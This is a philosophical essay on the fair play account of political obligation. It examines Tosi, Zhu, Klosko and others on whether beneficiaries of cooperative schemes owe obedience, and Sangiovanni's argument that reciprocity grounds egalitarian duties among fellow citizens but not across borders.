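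Tosi (2015), in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, proposes a standard of cooperation that ordinary citizens can meet. He borrows Hart's idea of a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify which other rules are valid law. In a system that has one, Tosi says, only the officials need to regard the rules as requirements that people ought to follow. Everyone else can count as cooperating simply by recognizing that the rules are valid. This is a good test of whether a society has rules, but it seems too weak a test of cooperation, because people can follow rules without cooperating. A man who knows that the tax code is valid, but pays only because he fears an audit, would count as a cooperator, and so would most subjects of an efficient tyranny.

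If Arneson is right, fair play gives a citizen no reason to comply when the others comply only from fear. An occupying army might tax a province and build good roads with the money. The residents use the roads but pay only because soldiers come to the door. If one of them evades the tax and the others have to pay more, they have a complaint about the extra cost. They cannot complain that he took advantage of their willingness to do their part, because they showed none. He may still have other reasons to pay.

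Most states are not like that province, even though all of them punish tax evasion. A woman may be glad to pay her share and still want penalties for people who don't, so that they don't exploit her. We can distinguish her from the man who dreads the audit by asking whether she would still pay if the penalties applied to everyone but her. If she would, the penalties protect her cooperation rather than replace it. An actual state presumably contains people of both kinds, and the obligation would then be to the willing ones. Citizens have less to reciprocate when more of the state's benefits come from people who contribute only out of fear.

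### Repaying in cakes

Even if citizens cooperate and owe one another a return, they may not owe obedience, which is what political obligation requires. A debt does not usually have to be repaid in such a specific way. Jiafeng Zhu calls this problem a "justificatory gap". He accepts that people who benefit from a scheme may owe its members a fair return, but he sees no reason why that return must be obedience.

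Zhu and Brown both discuss a case in which the members of a community clean its walkways every Saturday. John, who runs on them, refuses to join in. Since he doesn't want to free ride, he bakes cakes every week and leaves them at the community center, where the people who clean the paths enjoy them very much. John seems to have reciprocated. If he has, perhaps a citizen who dislikes some legal duty can instead do something else that her compatriots value.

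Klosko had used a similar objection against a rival theory. In *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* (1998), he argues that gratitude cannot explain political obligation because it leaves the form of the return open, while a state needs obligations with a fixed content, such as paying a particular tax by a particular date. He thought fair play could provide them when a scheme supplies indispensable public goods that require "regulated cooperation". Zhu argues that fair play has much the same problem as gratitude.

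The standard reply is that everyone else in the scheme has given up the freedom to choose how to contribute, so a person who keeps that freedom has taken something extra. Tosi (2016) recognizes in *Playing Fair and Following the Rules* that this reply is not enough, because Zhu can say that John should make up for this extra freedom by baking more cakes.

Another reply is that the scheme would collapse if everyone chose how to contribute. Zhu answers that schemes generally don't depend on people whose only obligation would come from fair play. He also thinks the reply begs the question. If the walkways fall into ruin because people bake instead of cleaning them, the bakers are at fault only if they had a duty to clean, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

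Tosi himself thinks free riding is wrong because it is disrespectful, whether or not the scheme would actually collapse. The free rider plans to enjoy benefits that exist only because others follow the rules, without following them himself. If everyone did this, there would be no benefits left to enjoy. Tosi says the same is true of people like John, who would make a return of their own choosing. They too claim a higher status than the people who follow the rules.

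But Brown would grant this freedom only to someone who is confident that enough others are following the rules. If everyone adopted that plan, many people would clean walkways, some would bake, and the paths would stay clean, so Tosi's test doesn't obviously rule it out. His argument also implies that John disrespects his neighbors, which is hard to believe when they are happy with the cakes.

A train company would have more trouble with such repayments. In *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, Tosi (2017) imagines passengers who offer delightful conversation instead of a fare, or advice to the conductor about speeds and shortcuts. Even if these services were worth as much as a ticket, passengers would offer whatever suited them rather than what the railway needed. This is a good reason for the railway to insist on fares, but it is the argument from collapse again. It also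 doesn't explain why the railway shouldn't have to accept conversation when John's neighbors may accept cakes.

### Klosko on who decides

Klosko (2025) examines that difference in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*. He agrees that John has done nothing wrong, but contrasts him with Alicia, who lives in a country that its armed forces defend well. The law requires her to begin two years of military service at eighteen, but she would rather make documentaries that publicize the military's exploits. Klosko wants to show why Alicia may not make films instead of serving, even though John may bake.

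He begins with proportionality, which requires a return roughly in line with the sacrifices others have made. This limits both what the recipient may offer and what the others may demand. They cannot demand a sacrifice greater than the benefit is worth to her, a limit Klosko calls the benefit condition. They also cannot simply assign her a task. Suppose Clara's neighbors spend a weekend trimming the trees on their street and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. She cares enough about the trees for the exchange to be worthwhile, but the demand is still unfair because her neighbors chose work they liked and gave her no say.

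People will disagree about what is proportionate. For example, Dolores's neighbors take turns driving the children to school, but Dolores, who doesn't like to drive, writes a poem in their honor instead. She may have worked hard on it, and one neighbor may love it while another would have preferred a morning off. Klosko thinks there may be no truth about who is right in such a case beyond what people feel.

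He adds that people are poor judges of their own contributions. Psychologists have found that people tend to overrate their own performance and to show self-serving bias, judging moral questions in ways that favor their own interests. If citizens each decided what their own share was, even those who sincerely wanted to do it would therefore tend to do too little. Klosko observes that Zhu and Brown give this danger little attention.

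For some goods, the parties can settle the question by negotiating. If Elvira wants to play her cello at a potluck supper instead of bringing a dish, she can ask the organizers. If they refuse, she can bring a dish or stay home. If Dolores's neighbors turn down the poem, she can find another way to get her children to school. By the same reasoning, John may bake because his neighbors accept the cakes. If they didn't, and he couldn't reach an agreement, Klosko says he should run somewhere else.

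Zhu takes the case to show that the choice is John's, but on Klosko's account, then, his neighbors can veto it. The example can't be used to decide between these readings, because in it the neighbors enjoy the cakes. If they disliked sweets and wanted help with the sweeping, John's baking would look much less like repayment.

Negotiation is harder when the group cannot exclude anyone. Clara will enjoy the trees whether or not her neighbors accept her offer to work in the community garden instead. Klosko thinks she may often decide for herself in such cases, even if the scheme might fail as a result. His example is a public radio station that asks its listeners for ten dollars a month. Alex listens but doesn't think the programs are worth that much to him, and the station can't easily prove him wrong because tastes vary widely. It could warn him that it would close if everyone gave as little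 as he does, but Alex and the other listeners could live without it.

They could not live without defense, the rule of law or protection from deadly diseases. Klosko calls these indispensable goods, his newer name for presumptive ones. Unlike public radio, they give nearly everyone benefits that outweigh the burdens, and letting them disappear would be unacceptable. So the people who provide them may demand specific contributions, and Alicia has to serve. Klosko treats this duty as a presumption, which she could rebut with a strong enough reason.

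Her best reply is that the country is already well defended without her. Klosko answers that defense is never finished, because an army has to be ready again next year. If the trees need trimming only once every ten years, by contrast, a man who finds them freshly trimmed can reasonably work in the garden instead.

That does not refute Brown's proposal, under which Alicia may film only while she is confident that enough others are serving. Klosko's reply is the best argument in the paper. If the army needs only half of the eligible adults, the other half can stay home. Staying home is then a benefit of the scheme that many people would like, and Alicia takes it for herself while everyone else has to wait for a draft lottery. Tosi's test missed this unfairness because Alicia's plan would not defeat itself if everyone adopted it.

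The argument is strongest when Alicia's alternative is more pleasant than the army, as filming presumably is. If she offered three years of night shifts in a military hospital, few others would want the exemption on those terms, and it would be odd to say that she had grabbed it. Alicia might misjudge even this exchange, but a board with no stake in it could judge it for her. Self-serving bias is a reason not to let people decide their own cases, but it doesn't show that nobody may approve a substitute.

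Alicia can also say that the officials who reject her offer have biases of their own. Klosko admits this, and makes the same point about an apartment building whose residents paint the hallways while Godfried, who dislikes painting, makes them lunch. Either side may be overrating its own work. Klosko thinks the solution must be "moral rather than epistemic", meaning that the parties should stop trying to establish who is right and find a fair way to decide. When people need a common policy but disagree about it, and each has an interest in seeing it reflect their own values, a vote treats them as equals. Alicia should then accept the result because more people voted for it, even if she still thinks they are mistaken. Klosko calls this an "epistemic sacrifice" and counts it among the burdens that everyone in the scheme bears.

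This works well for taxes. A woman who withholds a thousand dollars from the treasury and gives it to her local school keeps nothing for herself, but she has put her own decision in place of her fellow citizens' vote on how to divide the money between schools and sewers. If everyone did that, appealing causes would probably have plenty of money and sewers very little.

It works less well when Klosko also lets voters decide which goods are indispensable. He needed that category to explain why Alicia must serve while Alex may keep his ten dollars. If a majority can declare public radio indispensable, Alex has to pay after all, and so might the reluctant listener in Nozick's neighborhood. Klosko could reply that some needs are beyond serious dispute, and he does say that the existence of a list of such needs can hardly be doubted. But then the list has to identify the goods that a majority may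 require everyone to support, because a vote can't make everyone need something. Voters can still fairly decide how to provide those goods.

Klosko's last consideration is coordination. American factories built about three million cars in 1941. After the government created the War Production Board to direct the economy, they built only 139 more during the rest of the war, while the aircraft industry, which had been fairly small, built some 300,000 planes. Klosko finds it inconceivable that this could have happened if each company had decided for itself how to help. In the covid pandemic, Denmark largely locked down while Sweden kept its schools and restaurants open, and Sweden's death rate was more than 50 percent higher. Klosko argues that either policy needed people to follow it. He doesn't claim that Denmark chose better, since some people may think the open schools were worth a higher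 death rate.

Brown draws a different lesson from wartime production. As Klosko reports her view, a country's defense also depends on scientists, workers and companies doing many things that no law requires, so citizens can repay their debt in those ways. Klosko replies that fair play covers only the burdens that people share under rules, and that we may owe gratitude to those who do more. This reply is partly a matter of definition. The rules help explain why Alicia owes her compatriots something, while nobody owes the street musician anything. But it doesn't follow that she can repay them only by following the same rules. A machinist who volunteers for extra shifts at an aircraft factory is helping to defend the people who serve in the army. To insist that she serve in the army too, Klosko has to rely on the lottery or the vote.

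His reasons also don't cover every law, as a case from Tosi shows. An engineer fits her car with a system that cuts its emissions by more than a carbon tax would have led her to, and she doesn't pay the tax. Suppose that the tax exists only to reduce emissions and that anyone can measure her car's emissions. There is no dispute about proportionality for bias to distort, the air would be cleaner if everyone did the same, and she has not taken an exemption that others are waiting for. She has still put her own judgment above the result of a vote, which may be wrong. But if it is, the reason seems to be that she owes respect to a fair procedure, not that she has failed to return a benefit.

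Klosko has therefore shown that when goods everyone needs depend on a common plan, people may not choose their own way to repay others for them. That covers much of what states do, including most taxation. But political obligation would also have to cover the engineer and laws that contribute little to any indispensable good, and his argument doesn't extend to them.

### Duties that officials create

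A law that parliament has just passed has not yet benefited anyone, so it is unclear how anyone could already owe obedience to it in return. William Edmundson gives the example of a speed limit. If the state decrees 55 miles per hour and drivers settle on 65, he says, fair play requires people to drive at 65. Even if they settle on 55, the duty comes from what drivers do, and the decree served only as a suggestion they followed.

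Tosi answers that fair play justifies a scheme's rules as a system, not one at a time. In an example from his 2017 paper, neighbors who maintain a communal well adopt a rule that lets Jones assign emergency repairs. When the pump breaks and Jones picks someone to fix it, that person has a duty to do so, even though the order has not yet benefited anyone. She has already benefited from the whole arrangement, which includes Jones's authority. A state's constitution similarly gives its legislature the power to change people's duties.

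Tosi uses this idea to derive the rights he thinks a legitimate state has over its subjects. These are a claim to their obedience, the freedom to enforce its laws, the power to change their duties, and an immunity, which means that subjects can cancel these rights only through the procedures the rules provide. Only the members' claim that others follow the rules comes directly from fair play. The other rights come from the rules, much as contractual rights come from a contract's terms once people have agreed to it. Tosi admits that fair play can't settle how severely to punish. Most people find it no burden to refrain from murder, so a murderer gains little unfair freedom compared with them, and a harsh sentence needs some other justification.

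This is a good answer for the well, but Edmundson's drivers are still a problem. If everyone is driving at 65, a person who does the same gives the others the "similar submission" that Hart thought they could claim. Tosi can reply that she owes obedience to the whole system, which includes the 55 limit. But the others have not made the sacrifice of keeping to 55, and it is hard to see how she takes advantage of them by not making it either.

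### Better schemes that nobody built

Suppose the valley could have protected itself just as well by restoring an upstream marsh for 3,000 as by building the barrier for 5,000. Each household would have paid 30 instead of 50. The barrier is still worth more than 50 to nearly all of them, so fair play seems to require them to pay for it and be satisfied. Calvin Normore, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that this makes fairness "a powerfully conservative principle". It depends on what people gain from the scheme they have, not on how much more they might have gained from another.

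Dagger and Lefkowitz reply that people who owe a scheme their support may still try to change it, perhaps even through civil disobedience. A household can pay its 50 and campaign for the marsh. This seems right with respect to the other payers, since they have each paid 50 for the existing protection, and a household that withholds its share does nothing to restore the marsh. Civil disobedience is harder to reconcile with the obligation, because it involves breaking rules that people have a duty of fair play to follow. It is permissible only because that duty can be outweighed, for example by the need to end a serious injustice.

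Arneson goes further and says that a scheme must be "good enough" to create any obligations. If it blocks a significantly better one, he counts it as harmful, not beneficial. This answers Normore's complaint directly, but it may release too many people from their obligations. Almost any tax code blocks a better one, and citizens disagree about which reform would be better. If each of them could stop paying based on their own judgment, Klosko's worries about bias would apply again.

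It also matters why the better scheme doesn't exist. If the neighbors chose the barrier in good faith, they have a strong claim to everyone's 50. But suppose one family owns the quarry that supplied the stone, and talked the others out of the marsh by hiding the surveyor's estimate. That family can hardly complain of unfair treatment when a household refuses to pay. The other neighbors still can, since they were deceived too and have paid for a barrier that keeps that household dry.

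## Sangiovanni's case for equality among fellow contributors

Klosko thinks Alicia has to serve in the army only if her country's scheme divides its benefits and burdens fairly, but the principle of fair play does not specify what a fair division is. In small schemes, fair division seems to have little to do with equality. Two passengers on the same train owe the same fare, even if one is riding to an interview for a job that will make her rich and the other is going to the movies. If she gets the job, she doesn't owe him part of her salary.

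In "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007), Sangiovanni defends reciprocity-based internationalism, the view that people who jointly sustain a state have egalitarian obligations to one another and that weaker duties of justice apply beyond the state.

### The argument of 2007

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, divides the argument into a normative part, about what reciprocity requires, and an empirical part, about where it exists. With the step from reciprocity to equality written out, the normative part is:

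1. What people owe one another as a matter of socioeconomic justice depends on the relations in which they actually stand.
2. People who benefit from basic collective goods owe a fair return to those who help provide them.
3. When people provide these goods for one another, a fair return includes limits on inequality between them.
4. So people have egalitarian obligations to one another when, and only when, they jointly provide these goods.

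The empirical part applies this to the world as it is:

5. Members of a state jointly provide these goods.
6. People in different states do not.
7. So egalitarian obligations hold within states and not between them.

Basic collective goods are goods people need to form and act on a plan of life, and that they provide jointly through the state. Bost (2025), in *Justice in a Globalized World*, lists protection from physical harm, access to a market regulated by law, and a stable system of property rights. People contribute to them by obeying the law, paying taxes, voting and trusting public institutions. They don't have to contribute equally. As Heaney explains the view, someone who contributes slightly less than a neighbor has just as strong a claim to equality.

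Some egalitarians reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes Simon Caney, who imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one prosperous and the other extremely poor. A member of the first has far more than a member of the second, although they have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. Caney cannot see why this is fair. The entry responds with an example in which the island of Atlantis rises from the sea into a world that is already just. Every Atlantean has a few diamonds and so is much richer than the average person elsewhere. If Caney is right, the island's appearance makes the world unjust, which many people find hard to believe.

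Atlantis is the better test of whether inequality between strangers is unjust in itself, because nobody in the example is in need. One of Caney's societies is desperately poor, and Sangiovanni can object to that without appealing to equality. According to Bost, Sangiovanni thinks everyone should have food, shelter, clothing and sanitation, and treats this as a humanitarian concern that does not depend on reciprocity. To test their disagreement about inequality alone, Caney would have to make both societies comfortable and one richer, and his example would then lose much of its appeal.

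But the first premise doesn't specify which relations matter. Someone could accept everything Sangiovanni says about reciprocity and still think that trade, or a history of colonial rule, also creates egalitarian obligations. The words "only when" in the fourth premise rule this out, but showing that joint provision is enough to create such obligations doesn't show that it is necessary. In *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*, Barry and Valentini examine seven kinds of argument for confining equality to the state, each based on a difference between the domestic and global arenas, and find none conclusive, even in combination.

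### What the rich owe in a nightwatchman state

Suppose an engineer earns a million euros a year from a valve she has patented. Her patent is valuable because courts enforce it and because most of her rivals don't copy the valve, though they easily could. Her customers can afford it because they have secure businesses of their own. People who earn a fiftieth of what she does walk past her full warehouse at night without breaking in. Without all this, her design would earn her almost nothing.

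Defenders of market incomes often appeal to a worker's marginal product, the amount that one person's work adds to total output. On this view, if the engineer's work adds a million euros, she has contributed that much and may keep it. Sangiovanni replies in his 2023 book that her ability to generate a marginal product depends on millions of other people in a division of labor, and on the institutions that support it. He compares this argument with Bourgeois's. Bourgeois emphasized what people contribute through their work, while Sangiovanni emphasizes what they do to maintain the institutions that make such work possible.

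The engineer will say that she has already paid for all of this through her employees' wages and the taxes that helped fund the courts. Sangiovanni answers with his argument about the nightwatchman state, a minimal state that provides courts, police and an army but no public schools, public health care or redistribution of wealth. As Heaney reports the argument, rich residents who pay their full share of what these services cost still don't make a fair return by continuing to support such a state. They could not acquire or keep their wealth unless poorer residents also obeyed its property laws and paid its taxes.

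The flood barrier example helps explain why paying one's taxes might not be enough. The valley still had a large gain after everyone had paid for the barrier, but the dispute with the Hills and the Brooks was only about how to share the cost. In a state, the gain includes most of what anyone earns or owns. The engineer's taxes may cover her share of the cost of the courts, but we would still have to decide how to divide the wealth that the courts make possible.

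A warehouse owner's poorest neighbor gives up more than she does to keep the rules and gets less from them. She might reply that they enjoy the same protection, since the police will come if either of them calls. But the police guard a warehouse for her and a rented room for him, and the law against theft is much harder for him to obey if he is hungry.

This is a good reason to think the nightwatchman state treats him unfairly, but it doesn't show how much more he should have. The rich might make a fair return by paying for a decent minimum income and good public schools, and still be many times richer than he is. The argument also makes it easy to count as a contributor, since obeying the law and paying taxes are enough, and Heaney goes on to argue that many foreigners qualify.

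### Dividing a gain of 100

A society of two makes the question of how much easier to see. Nora and Paul each have 10 when they live without common institutions, because neither dares to grow more than they can guard. Then they agree on rules of property and exchange, and both keep them. Nora's skills turn out to be worth much more than Paul's under these rules, and she ends up with 100 while he has 20. They now have 120 between them instead of 20, so their institutions have produced a gain of 100. They could divide it in several ways:

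| How they divide the gain | Nora has | Paul has |
|---|---|---|
| By market prices | 100 | 20 |
| In proportion to taxes paid | 93 | 27 |
| In proportion to hours worked | 70 | 50 |
| Equally | 60 | 60 |

In the second row, Nora and Paul pay for their institutions with a flat-rate tax, so she pays five times as much as he does. In the third, she works 60 hours a week and he works 40. Both rows divide the gain in proportion to contribution, but the results are very different. A third measure of contribution is how well each person has kept the rules. Nora and Paul have both kept them fully, so dividing the gain in proportion to that measure gives them equal shares.

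Sangiovanni has a reason to reject taxes as the measure of contribution. Nora can pay five times as much only because she earns five times as much, and she earns it under rules that Paul helps to maintain. Giving her credit for the whole difference would count part of his contribution as hers. This reason applies less clearly to hours worked. If she works 60 hours because she chooses to and Paul could do the same, it is hard to see why the extra 20 should earn her no credit.

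*Fair Terms of Social Cooperation Among Equals* (Otsuka 2023) describes another proportional rule. A wealthy carpenter has built a sailboat without a sail, and a poor weaver has made sails. The two products are worth more together than apart. If the weaver is desperate for the money, the carpenter could drive a hard bargain and take most of the extra proceeds. Otsuka thinks they avoid such exploitation if they agree to divide the extra in proportion to what each product would have fetched alone. Suppose the boat would have sold for 800 and the sails for 200, but together they sell for 1,300. The carpenter then gets 240 of the extra 300 and the weaver 60.

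This rule gives Nora and Paul half the gain each, but only because each had 10 alone. If Nora had been the better guard and had started with 15 to Paul's 5, she would get 75 of the gain and end up with 90, while he would end up with 30. It would be odd if what fellow citizens owe one another depended on how well each would have survived without a state. Otsuka offers the case as an analogy for workplace pensions that pool their members' risks, and he does not claim that a proportional split makes up for an unjust starting point.

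A different argument for the equal split is that Nora and Paul are equally indispensable. If either of them stopped keeping the rules, both would be back to 10. The whole gain of 100 therefore depends on each of them, which gives them equally good claims to it. Since they can't both have all of it, they should divide it equally.

This works for two people but not for a country. The engineer would lose nothing measurable if one poor resident of France moved away, but she would lose nearly everything if all the poor left or stopped obeying the law. The argument from indispensability therefore has to treat the poor as a group, and it isn't obvious that the group's claim extends to each member.

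The table also assumes that Nora works equally hard whatever she is paid. If an equal split made her cut back so much that they had only 80 between them, or 40 each, both would be better off under an arrangement that left her with 70 and Paul with 45. Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least, would permit this. Egalitarian obligations can therefore leave some people richer than others.

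Egalitarian critics such as G. A. Cohen would ask why Nora needs the extra pay if she really accepts that she and Paul should be equals. A common reply is that principles of justice apply to institutions, not to choices like hers. In *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, Lister (2019) partly defends this reply by arguing that some duties of justice hold only if others reciprocate. If so, Nora might not have to work hard for equal pay while other talented people hold out for more.

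### From a fair return to an equal one

The most promising defense of the third premise comes from Rawls. On Otsuka's reading, Rawls's most fundamental idea is society as a fair system of cooperation, and he uses equality to explain what makes cooperation fair. Rawls regards citizens as equals because they all have, to the minimum degree needed to cooperate over a whole life, the two moral powers: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Otsuka quotes Jonathan Quong, who says that on this conception "equality is a principle to regulate cooperative activity" and cooperation is not a means to equality. This suits Sangiovanni well because it explains why equality could matter between Nora and Paul even if neither has to be equal to an Atlantean.

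Rawls also holds that reciprocity requires everyone to benefit compared with a benchmark of equality. The market split benefits Nora by 90 and Paul by 10 when measured from the 10 that each had at the start, but it leaves Paul 40 worse off than an equal split of 60 each. Rawls uses the equal benchmark even when people already have unequal holdings, and he accepts that the owners of large properties may lose greatly when their society becomes just.

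Nora will want to know why 60 is the right place to start. The best answer may be that nobody owned the gain before there were rules of ownership. She can say that her original 10 was hers, but she can't claim 90 of the gain on the ground that she owns it, because she would own it only under the rules whose fairness is in question. Paul has no prior claim to it either. If they are choosing the rules as equals, it makes sense to begin with equal shares and ask anyone who wants more to give a reason.

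The same answer explains why the train and the barrier are different. The passengers board with jobs they already have, and the households already own their homes. Rawls applied his principles only to the basic structure of a society, the major institutions that allocate the advantages of cooperation. He did not apply them to churches or universities, which operate within that structure, and we should not apply them to a railway either. The woman with the new job may owe something to the man going to the movies, but she would owe it because they are fellow citizens, not because they are fellow passengers.

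A libertarian might object that the gain does have an earlier owner, because people own their talents whatever the law says and so have a right to whatever others freely pay for them. Sangiovanni would reply that courts decide which agreements are binding, and that a talent for designing valves is worth little where anyone may copy the designs. This seems right about the engineer's million, but it is less convincing about a singer whose neighbors would bring her food in exchange for a song even if there were no state.

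*Contribution, Reciprocity, and Justice* raises a harder problem because it also starts from reciprocity. It argues that people who contribute more to society can deserve more for that reason, even when the difference is a matter of luck. If reciprocity means making a return for what others have done, it is natural to think that those who have done more should get more. Sangiovanni therefore has to explain why contributing entitles people to an equal share regardless of how much they contribute.

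Sangiovanni could say that doing one's part is what matters. On the train, all riders who have paid the fare have the same claim to a seat, though the fare is trivial for some and a sacrifice for others. Rawls treats the moral powers similarly, since a person with an unusually refined sense of justice doesn't count as more of a citizen. If Paul has done everything the rules require, Nora cannot complain that he is a lesser member of the scheme.

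This is a good argument for equal standing, which is not the same as equal shares. Two of Otsuka's examples show the difference. In the first, some surfers in Malibu choose not to work, though they had the same opportunities as everyone else, and capitalists offer them sweatshop terms when they get hungry. Both sides would gain, and the starting point was fair, but Otsuka thinks the capitalists would be taking advantage of the surfers and failing to regard them as equals. In the second, the carpenter who keeps 240 of the extra 300 may still show the weaver the respect an equal deserves. So respecting Paul as an equal member might be compatible with paying him less than Nora.

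So the third premise is plausible if it sets a presumption of equal shares and less so if it requires them. Nora has to justify having 100 while Paul has 20, and she can't do it by pointing to market prices, because they depend on the rules that she and Paul are trying to evaluate. Her longer hours might justify 70. Even the presumption is a much stronger conclusion than the engineer would accept, and it rules out the nightwatchman state, which does nothing to limit inequality.

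### Why the argument stops at the border

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel also confine equality to the state, but they appeal to coercion. Blake argues that states have to justify forcing their laws on autonomous people, and that egalitarian principles provide the justification. Nagel adds that a state coerces its citizens in their own name. Sangiovanni argues that the obligation comes from what people provide for one another, whether or not anyone forces them to.

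If Nora and Paul hired a guard to enforce their rules, and they go on keeping the rules after the guard retires, they still have a gain of 100 to divide, and Paul's complaint about having 20 seems just as good as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that views like Sangiovanni's may bring coercion back in, because the threat of losing public goods could itself be coercive if people can't live even minimally decent lives without them. But Paul objects to how the rules divide what he and Nora produce together. Nora isn't threatening to stop keeping the rules, and his complaint doesn't depend on such a threat.

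Sangiovanni gives two reasons why the global order differs from a state. First, its authority is very narrow in range. International bodies lend money to governments and recognize states as legal actors, but they don't register marriages or respond to burglaries. Second, the global order depends on states to exist and function. In a passage Heaney quotes, Sangiovanni says it lacks the financial, legal, administrative and sociological means "to sustain (on its own) any kind of society at all".

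The first reason supports a difference of degree, and Sangiovanni seems to accept this. Heaney describes a continuum on which obligations weaken as people share fewer institutions, with regional bodies such as the European Union somewhere in the middle. According to the encyclopedia, Sangiovanni's view could require people to share fairly any public goods the global system comes to produce, while still allowing great inequality between citizens of different countries. Bost notes that if other organizations became better than states at providing basic collective goods, the demands of justice could shift to those organizations. On Sangiovanni's view, it would not be enough for people to affect one another. For example, a frost in Brazil can double the price of coffee in Finland even if Finns and Brazilians provide nothing jointly.

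The second reason is less persuasive. A court depends on the police to carry out its rulings, but we still think the court contributes something, and we treat the two as parts of one legal system. States and international institutions might likewise be parts of one larger system that provides people with what they need, even if the international part could not provide it alone.

Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, makes a similar point. He proposes a longer list of the goods people need to act on a plan of life, and argues that whichever list we adopt, states in a globalized world often depend on the international system to provide those goods. Patients in a Lisbon hospital, for example, need Portuguese taxes and law, but they may also need drugs that arrive under trade agreements on ships that follow international rules. If this criticism is right, the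 sixth premise is false or at least badly exaggerated.

A defender of Sangiovanni could reply that depending on others is different from providing something together with them. The encyclopedia quotes Brian Barry, who denied that trade creates duties of fair play, however many people take part. The spice trade, he said, did not unite East and West in a single cooperative enterprise. But the spice trade had no body like the World Trade Organization. Where governments have agreed to common rules and each accepts some burden to keep them, the relation looks more like Hart's joint enterprise than like an ordinary sale. The Lisbon hospital probably depends on both kinds of relation, and the argument for equality would apply at most to what the common rules produce.

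Maffettone thinks we should worry about inequality mainly because of its effects on poverty reduction and on the shape of international institutions. A rich country might send forty lawyers to a trade negotiation where a poor one can afford two, and the resulting treaty would probably favor the rich country. Sangiovanni can object to this and still confine egalitarian justice to the state. Rawls, who also confined it to the state, held in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that inequalities between peoples are unjust when they have unjust effects on the relations between them. Limiting inequality for this reason might require large transfers, but they could stop once negotiations were fair.

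### Citizenship as a shared role

The 2007 argument explains what the engineer owes but not why she should see her poorest neighbor as more than one of millions of people who happen to obey the same laws. Sangiovanni's later work on solidarity fills this gap. In *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015), he asks in what sense social justice is a demand of solidarity, and questions whether shared identity or experience is necessary or sufficient for solidarity. He proposes in his 2023 book that citizens can identify with one another because they share a role.

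Sangiovanni uses "role" to mean a position that social or legal convention defines for carrying out certain tasks within a larger division of labor. Doctors share a role, and many see their daily work as part of a larger practice of promoting health. Citizens can see themselves as joint authors of their institutions, both through official politics and by supporting the informal norms that laws need to work. Those who identify with this role care how their combined actions affect other citizens' prospects and feel that their own lives go better when their society does well.

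Like Sangiovanni, nationalists think that citizens should identify with one another, but they base this on a common culture. According to Sangiovanni, they believe that a shared identity should define what citizens do together, whereas he thinks that this identity comes partly from what they do together. He also distinguishes his view from constitutional patriotism, which unites citizens through a commitment to principles such as liberty and justice. Citizens disagree deeply about such principles, but he thinks they can still identify with one another, and with residents who are not citizens, as people who keep the same institutions going and intend to continue.

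Solidarity also requires citizens to overcome adversity together. Sangiovanni's examples include poverty, pandemics, the effects of imperfect markets and the legacies of racism and colonialism. Citizens should be willing to compromise with people they disagree with, and to divide the joint social product fairly, in a way that recognizes what each person contributes. He gives them two reasons to do so. The first is prudential, because if being a citizen is an important part of someone's life, she betrays herself by abandoning the others. The second is fairness, because someone who won't help maintain just or nearly just institutions, or won't support policies that divide the product fairly, free rides on those who do.

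Only fairness makes this a moral requirement, so the core of the 2007 argument survives, and a footnote refers readers to that paper for a longer version. Identification matters because it explains much of what people gain from a shared project, but Sangiovanni says it isn't a necessary condition. He imagines the Sioux resisting a government that wants to take their land. An outsider who lives among them, and whose way of life is also under threat, would free ride if she left the resistance to them. Likewise, the engineer can't escape her obligations by declaring that she feels no attachment to her country, since the courts protect her patent whatever she feels.

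The book changes the account of what citizens contribute and what they owe in return. In the 2007 paper, the most important contributions were compliance and taxes, which even a resentful citizen can provide. The book adds arguing over institutions and reforming them. It also describes the return as a fair division that recognizes everyone's contribution, whereas the paper described it in terms of equality. The new wording fits a presumption of equal shares, but it would also fit a proportional split.

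The charge of free riding has changed too. In the older argument, the rich in the nightwatchman state take unfair advantage of poor people who obey the law, even if nobody has proposed a fairer division. In the book, a citizen who opposes fair policies free rides on others working to maintain fair institutions. That charge is clearest in a society where many people already support such policies. In a nightwatchman state where nobody does, Sangiovanni would have to rely on the older argument.

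Sangiovanni would also have trouble asking the poor of that state to identify with their role. He says himself that workers under capitalism have little reason to unite as producers, because that role causes their oppression, and better reason to unite as people who share the condition of being exploited. The hungry man who walks past the engineer's warehouse could say the same about citizenship. He helps to keep up the institutions that make her rich, but he may feel more solidarity with others who are hungry than with her.

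## From shared contribution to priority for fellow citizens

In 2006, gross national income per person was about $43,500 in Sweden and $260 in Niger. Sweden uses much of its tax revenue to help people who are poor by Swedish standards, though the same money would relieve far worse poverty in Niger. Klosko (2008), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, asks what could justify this if every life counts equally. Sangiovanni's argument doesn't settle the matter, because even if the engineer owes her poorest neighbor a limit on the inequality between them, someone abroad may be hungrier than he is.

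Klosko thinks a good answer must identify a morally important difference between relations within a country and relations across borders, and must show why that difference calls for redistribution. He argues that Blake and Nagel fail to do the second. A state can justify its coercion even to its poorest citizens by pointing out that they couldn't lead autonomous lives without it, so it's unclear why the state must also limit inequality. He says distributive justice in Blake's argument functions "almost as a bribe" to secure people's consent. He finds a similar gap between reciprocity and redistribution in Sangiovanni's argument.

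### Obedience in exchange for protection

Klosko's own answer starts with the goods he calls presumptive, especially security. These goods require the cooperation of nearly everyone in a territory, so citizens jointly produce what they all consume, and the state compels them to take part. Klosko agrees with Hobbes that citizens obey in exchange for protection, which the state provides only to people who have to obey it.

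People also cooperate across borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Charles Beitz, who thought that economic and political interdependence might show that there is "a global scheme of social cooperation", in which case social obligation would not stop at national boundaries. Klosko grants that there is much international cooperation but thinks its products are less important. Trade and currency agreements help people do business, and that may be a public good, but people could live acceptable lives without it. States also choose whether to join these agreements, and individuals usually take part only through their states.

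He allows that this could change. If people everywhere had to cut their energy use severely to prevent dangerous warming, rich countries might owe poor ones significant redistribution. In 2008 he didn't think any such threat was severe enough yet. He says citizens of countries that can't defend themselves without allies may already owe something to a wider range of people.

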